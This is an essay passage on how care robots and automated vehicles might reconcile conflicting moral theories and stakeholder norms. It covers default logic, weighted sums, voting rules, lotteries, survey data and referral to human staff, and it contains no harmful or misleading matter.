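|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Do nothing | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Block the missile | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Continue the mission | Reject | Accept | Depends on how it compares sets of effects |

None of the four decisions is acceptable to all three theories. Double effect rules out both options in the trolley case, because pushing the man uses his death as a means and doing nothing allows a disproportionate harm.

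These figures are weak evidence of how often moral theories agree in ordinary situations. Bonnemains and colleagues define a dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision, and designed the drone case to bring out differences between the theories. A care robot mostly faces choices such as whether to bring a glass of water, and the three theories would probably agree on those.

Small modelling choices can also change the results. The utilitarian verdicts on the drone depend on the assumption that human safety outranks goods. Without it, the utilitarian version cannot compare the two decisions and returns "undetermined" for both. If the designer then treats "undetermined" as no objection and uses the more lenient way of comparing effects under the doctrine of double effect, continuing the mission is the only decision that no theory rejects, and the drone lets the civilians come to harm.

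Another choice reverses this outcome. Double effect rejects blocking the missile only because the drone's destruction counts as a harm and is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues raise the possibility that a machine should be expected to sacrifice itself when human life is in danger. If the designer restores the priority of human safety and stops counting the loss of the drone as a harm in its own right, all three theories accept blocking the missile under their definitions.

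Neither of these changes affects the philosophical dispute between the theories. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that their models are their own interpretations and that there is no consensus on how to translate the theories into code. A designer who reports that three theories agree should therefore also report whether they still agree under other reasonable interpretations.

### Using a language model to write the norms

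All of these methods need someone to write the norms in a formal language, which few relatives or doctors can do. In 2019 Liao and colleagues noted that laws are already written down, while manufacturers and users would have to write a document setting out their norms. They called the form of that document an open problem. A relative could now describe her views in ordinary words, and a language model could turn them into defaults.

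A model that does this has to give much the same norms however someone words the request. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested a related kind of consistency by asking three models to answer moral questions as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist. The scenarios involved conflicts such as truth against consequences and fairness against efficiency. For each scenario and ethical stance, they framed the question in three ways without changing the situation. Agents built on Google's Gemini model, together with human annotators, translated the answers into logical statements. The researchers then checked each pair of the three answers for contradictions.

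The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the ethical stance and the scenario. The models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) were all small, so larger ones may well do better. Three answers give only three pairs per scenario, so the individual rates are imprecise. Some contradictions may have come from the translation into logic, or from the framings, which raised slightly different moral tensions. The study is still a good reason not to use a model's first answer directly in a care robot.

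Inconsistent answers from a model can eliminate a shared verdict. Suppose a designer prompts a model for the doctor's norms in three different ways, and gets O twice and "wait and offer the dose again" once. If the designer enters all the answers as defaults, the doctor's norms will have an extension without N. The robot will conclude that the parties do not agree on calling the nurse, although the doctor never suggested waiting.

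If the same language model writes both the daughter's norms and the doctor's, and tends to add that a human should make the final decision, N will follow from both. This agreement may come from the model's training rather than from the two people, just as the siblings' letters in the yacht case may share one unreliable source. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe a system in which language models debate from different philosophical positions, with explicit settings for ethics and logic. They acknowledge that setting the weight of ethics to zero does not remove the values a model absorbed in training, and that no system based on language models can guarantee neutral reasoning.

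It therefore seems safer to have a model draft the norms and the parties approve them. The designer can ask the model for a party's norms in several ways and show that party any contradictions. People may find it hard to judge a list of defaults, so the designer should also show them what their norms imply in particular cases. For example, the daughter could read that under her norms the robot would wake the nurse at three in the morning over a refused tablet. If she accepts this, the robot can store the approved norms and use them that night without consulting the model again.

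## What a machine can do when no verdict is shared

Even when every party approves its own norms, there may be no action that all the parties accept. The procedure for finding shared verdicts then needs a fallback rule, and a constructed numerical example shows how much the choice of rule matters.

A care home wants its robot to check on residents at night. The robot could run a camera in every room, look in at each door once an hour, or check only on residents who ask. Families, residents and staff score the three policies, and each party accepts any policy it scores at 5 or more. The managers have given the parties weights that add up to 1.

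| | Weight | Camera | Hourly look-in | Checks on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Residents | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Staff | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Weight of parties that like it best | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weight of parties that accept it | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The camera has the highest weighted sum. It also wins a plurality vote in which each party gives its whole weight to its favourite. But residents and staff both find the camera unacceptable. The look-in is the one option acceptable to everyone, although only the staff rank it first.

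The weighted sum assumes that a point from the families means the same as a point from the residents. It also gives the families a reason to exaggerate, because the look-in would have won if they had scored the camera below 11.2. Finding a shared verdict does not require comparable scores, because the robot only needs a yes or no from each party.

If the residents lower their score for the look-in from 6 to 4, no policy is acceptable to everyone any more. The weighted sum for the look-in drops only to 5.4 and the camera still wins, so a designer who looked only at the winner would not notice the change.

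Baum and Slavkovik mention that when no option is permissible, a machine could choose the least objectionable one, ask a person, or defer action. The look-in is arguably the least objectionable policy here, since its lowest score is 4 and every other policy gets a 0 from someone. But the residents have said they don't accept it, and comparing the lowest scores again assumes that the parties use the same scale.

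### When one small party objects

Suppose we return to the original scores and add a fourth party with a weight of 0.01, a resident who accepts only checks on request. She rejects the look-in, so no policy is acceptable to everyone, and her objection has the same effect as it would if she had half the total weight. In a weighted sum, she could change a policy's total by at most 0.14 if her scores lay between 0 and 14 like everyone else's.

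A shared verdict becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If each of twenty parties independently had a 95% chance of accepting a policy, all twenty would accept it only about 36% of the time.

Weighted sums can allow vetoes too. If the resident scored both the camera and the look-in at −1,000, her small weight would still take 10 points off each, and checks on request would win. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, call an outcome fanatical when a moral theory with little support has an outsized effect like this. A designer could cap the scores, but then a party could not express that it regards something as absolutely forbidden.

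A single set of values can produce the same difficulty. Baum and Slavkovik's example is a program that has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing the post fits norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document, while leaving it up raises concerns about the child's dignity. If two considerations in favour are enough, the program may leave the post up. If any consideration against an option rules it out, there may be no permissible option.

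The care home could ignore parties below some minimum weight, but it seems wrong to dismiss the resident's objection to someone looking into her own bedroom because she is only one person. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, under which certain decisions belong to certain people whatever everyone else prefers. They suggest that institutional roles can also justify such a say, as with a doctor's judgement in a medical system. On this view, the resident should have a veto over checks in her own room but not in other rooms. The robot could then check on her only when she asks and look in on everyone else.

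Dividing up decisions like this does not always work. Sen proved that such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his example, a prude and a less inhibited man share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it go unread. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, the prude doesn't and the other man does, yet both would prefer the prude to read it. Their reasons are opposed, so their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense and a weak reason to override either man's choice.

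### Ranking the norms

A designer can also settle a conflict by deciding in advance which norm takes priority. Suppose two pedestrians ignore a red light and step in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by steering into a guardrail and injuring its passenger. The number of people at risk is a reason to protect the pedestrians, but their traffic violation is a reason to protect the passenger instead. In Horty's default logic, the car steers in one extension and does not steer in the other. If the designer ranks the violation above the number of people, only the second extension remains.

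In a paper in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Joris Graff objects that weak reasons never add up in a ranking. In Graff's example, keeping a promise would disappoint two friends, and the promise outranks each disappointment. It then outranks both together, and would outrank any number of them. The designer could write a separate norm for each combination that ought to outweigh the promise, but ten disappointments have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

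A ranking also favours the same party every time. If the care home ranked danger above refusal, the doctor would win every dispute about a dangerous refusal, and the daughter would have little reason to keep taking part.

### Numeric default logic

Graff proposes giving each reason a numerical strength. The strengths of the reasons for and against an action add up to a total, and other facts can change a reason's strength. An intensifier multiplies it by more than 1, an attenuator by a number between 0 and 1, and a disabler by 0. The machine ought to perform the action if the total is above a positive threshold, and ought not to if it is below a negative threshold.

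In the car example, the harm to the passenger starts as a reason of strength 1 against steering, and the larger number of pedestrians reduces it to 0.8. The harm to the pedestrians starts as a reason of strength 1 for steering, and their traffic violation reduces it to 0.4. The total is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the car should not steer. Weak reasons can now add up, so a promise of strength 5 outweighs one disappointment of strength 3 but not two.

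Numeric default logic always produces exactly one extension, which removes the dilemma. But like the early version of the Jiminy Advisor, it does not mark conclusions that both sides of a dispute support.

The result also depends on who chooses the numbers. As Graff notes, different strengths in the same network reproduce the other extension, in which the car steers. Graff interprets the totals as degrees of rightness, an idealized version of how strongly someone feels that they ought to do something. The daughter and the doctor would therefore have to agree on how strong a reason the patient's refusal is, which is roughly what they already disagree about.

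The logic cannot yet handle two actions that exclude each other, such as letting the refusal stand and having somebody override it. Each would count against the other, so the calculation would be circular. Graff leaves this problem to future work and suggests repeating the calculation until the values stop changing. Until then, because a total between the two thresholds gives no verdict, designers could set the thresholds far apart and have the machine refer close cases to a person.

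### Expected choiceworthiness and context

When the parties are moral theories, the weights can be credences, which represent how confident someone is in each theory or how many people support it. The weighted sum is then an action's expected choiceworthiness. According to Szabo and Modgil, the standard method in research on moral uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

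With fixed weights, this method satisfies the weak Pareto principle, because if every theory scores one action above another, the weighted sum does too. The method therefore never rejects an action that every theory ranks first, but it can reject one that every theory merely counts as acceptable, as it does with the look-in.

Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should depend on the situation. A theory that relies on rules deserves less weight in situations the rules' writers didn't foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park closed to vehicles. A theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less weight when the machine has little time or computing power. They prove that adjusting the weights separately for each action can violate the weak Pareto principle.

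Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The country is under a military blockade, and FROBO can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action. Two-level utilitarianism follows a rule where it has one and calculates only where it doesn't. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but it has to calculate the value of saving the insulin. Both theories prefer the left room:

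| Theory | Score, left | Score, right | Initial weight | Adjusted weight, left | Adjusted weight, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.87 |

Because FROBO has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of each calculated score by 0.1, then rescale the weights for each room so that they add up to 1. Both scores for the left room are calculated, so rescaling restores the initial weights. For the right room, only the act utilitarian score is calculated, so most of the weight moves to the other theory. With the initial weights, the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2. After the adjustment, the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2, even though both theories rank the left room higher.

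Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account, every department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, but men had the higher rate overall because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

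I think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. To find out how Berkeley treated women, we would look at each department separately, and by analogy we would trust what each theory recommends. The reversal also depends on an arbitrary feature of the scores. If two-level utilitarianism scored both rooms 3 points lower, it would still prefer the left room by 1 point, but the left room would now win 1 to 0. With fixed weights, subtracting the same number from all of one theory's scores can never change the winner.

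FROBO has good reason to doubt the case for the left room, because both theories' scores depend on the same hurried prediction that the blockade will continue. Including that doubt in the scores would be clearer. Suppose two-level utilitarianism would score the left room at 4 if the blockade continues and at 1 if it ends, and that both outcomes are equally likely. Its score for the left room is then 2.5, below the 3 for the right room. The two theories now rank the rooms differently, so the robot no longer has to override a shared verdict.

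### Votes and lotteries

Voting by rank avoids comparing the parties' scales, but the winner can depend on the voting rule. In the care home, the camera wins a plurality vote. The Borda count gives each party's first choice 2 points and its second choice 1, multiplied by the party's weight. Under that rule the look-in wins with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for the camera and 0.8 for checks on request.

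If the home rules out checks on request, the camera and the look-in tie at 0.5 each, so removing a losing policy has changed the result. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while satisfying the independence condition and the Pareto principle and avoiding making one person a dictator. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) weakens the independence condition, arguing that even options nobody can choose may provide useful context. It also notes that the Pareto criterion alone leaves some options unranked. A machine that acts only on shared verdicts has the same limitation.

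*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in which moral theories vote on each step, with a limited number of votes to use across all steps. Each theory's votes presumably have to be saved for the decisions that are most important under that theory, which should make it less worthwhile to exaggerate the importance of other decisions.

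A lottery would give every party some chance of getting its way. Suppose the residents score the look-in at 4, and the home draws a policy at random, giving each party's favourite a chance equal to the party's weight. The expected score is then 3.2 for the residents and 3.4 for the staff. Both would do better if the home chose the look-in, which scores 4 for the residents and 6 for the staff. A lottery makes more sense when the claims are equal and no compromise exists, as when two patients need the last dose of a medicine. Kolker and colleagues exclude random choices from their method, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

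### What surveys say about automated vehicles

The weights could come from public opinion. Graff suggests that a machine might learn the strengths of reasons from people's judgements about particular cases, which would give it roughly the average moral intuitions of a group. Researchers have put the most effort into collecting such judgements for automated vehicles.

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and kept the answers of 87. Most were students between 18 and 24. Each participant considered 24 dilemmas and chose one of two actions for the vehicle, or no action. The dilemmas varied in the physical and psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the vehicle's action, and the environmental damage.

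Gros and colleagues combined a ranking with weights. Their model chooses the action in the less severe category of physical harm, and compares weighted sums only if both actions fall into the same category. On average, it predicted 63.8% of the choices they had not used to fit it.

So the model got more than a third of the choices wrong, even in a group of similar people. Some of these errors probably reflect disagreement among the participants, but people also answer inconsistently, and the model may leave out things that mattered to them. Gros and colleagues did not estimate separate weights for each participant, which would have required a larger sample, so their results can't show how much the participants disagreed.

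Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the Moral Machine experiment had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The preference for saving more lives was widely shared, but the preference for saving younger people was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia than elsewhere. The participants were volunteers who had found the experiment's website, so they may not represent their countries well.

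Averages like these do not show whether everyone would accept an action. If a hundred people all score a policy at 6, they all accept it by the care home's standard. If 75 score it at 8 and 25 at 0, the average is still 6, but a quarter reject it. A designer who wants shared verdicts therefore has to ask people what they would accept as well as what they prefer.

Participants in the Dutch study strongly disfavoured rejecting both actions. They were answering hypothetical questions that asked them to choose, so this is only weak evidence about real vehicles. But it fits the common view that doing nothing in an emergency is also a decision.

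### When waiting takes a side

Kolker and colleagues test their planning method on a case in which waiting is itself dangerous. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Each hour that he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

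These figures give Hal a 75% chance of surviving if he takes the insulin at once and a 16% chance if he waits for the delivery. If he waits an hour and then takes it, his chance is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%. A machine that spent an hour deliberating on his behalf would more than halve his chance of survival, even if it then recommended taking the insulin. Carla would be in no danger during that hour, so the delay would favour her.

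A delay is neutral only if every option is still available afterwards and nobody is worse off in the meantime. Suppose the patient who refused his dose at ten o'clock can safely take it at any time before eleven. The robot can then wait until nearly eleven without siding with anyone. If it waits past eleven, the refusal stands in practice, and the robot has sided with the daughter. The care home faces a similar problem while deciding on a policy for night checks. If, until everyone agrees, the robot makes only the checks that residents ask for, the residents already have the policy they prefer and no reason to hurry.

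Kolker and colleagues treat waiting as one action among others. Their method builds on Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which one considers how a decision would look from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives reason for regret if it violates a moral theory, another action could have led to an outcome that did not, and the chosen action was more likely than the other to violate that theory. The machine picks the action with the lowest probability of such regret.

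In one example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a reasonable risk. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. The method always finds a best available action, even when every option violates some theory. But people still have to choose the theories and decide whether any of them takes priority.

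### Asking a person

Referring the decision to a person lets the machine avoid choosing between the parties, but the designer still has to choose the person. If the nurse on duty always overrides refusals, referring the dispute to her has much the same result as siding with the doctor. The parties may find it easier to agree in advance on who should decide than on what the decision should be. Their agreement would also carry more authority than weights the managers chose for them.

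Referral also takes people's time. If a robot in a home with forty residents referred one unresolved conflict per resident each night, and each took ten minutes, a nurse would spend nearly seven hours of a shift on them. A nurse who gets that many calls may start approving whatever the robot proposes, which in effect leaves the decisions to the robot.

The robot also needs a rule for when the nurse doesn't answer. It could choose the action that is easiest to reverse. Before eleven o'clock, this means keeping the tablet ready, watching the patient and calling again, because the patient can still take the dose late but nobody can undo a dose he has swallowed. After eleven, a missed dose may also do permanent harm, so the daughter and the doctor should decide beforehand what the robot should do if nobody has answered by then.

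If the machine asks the person for a reason, the answer can also help with later cases. Szabo and Modgil imagine a digital assistant helping a woman, Sally, choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. Malaga has the smaller carbon footprint, but the assistant reminds her that she usually prefers good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that the footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant has now learned when her usual preference does not apply. Similarly, the nurse might tell the robot that she is letting the refusal stand because the patient has just been sick and would not keep the tablet down. The robot could report this to the daughter and the doctor in the morning and ask whether they would both accept it as an exception.
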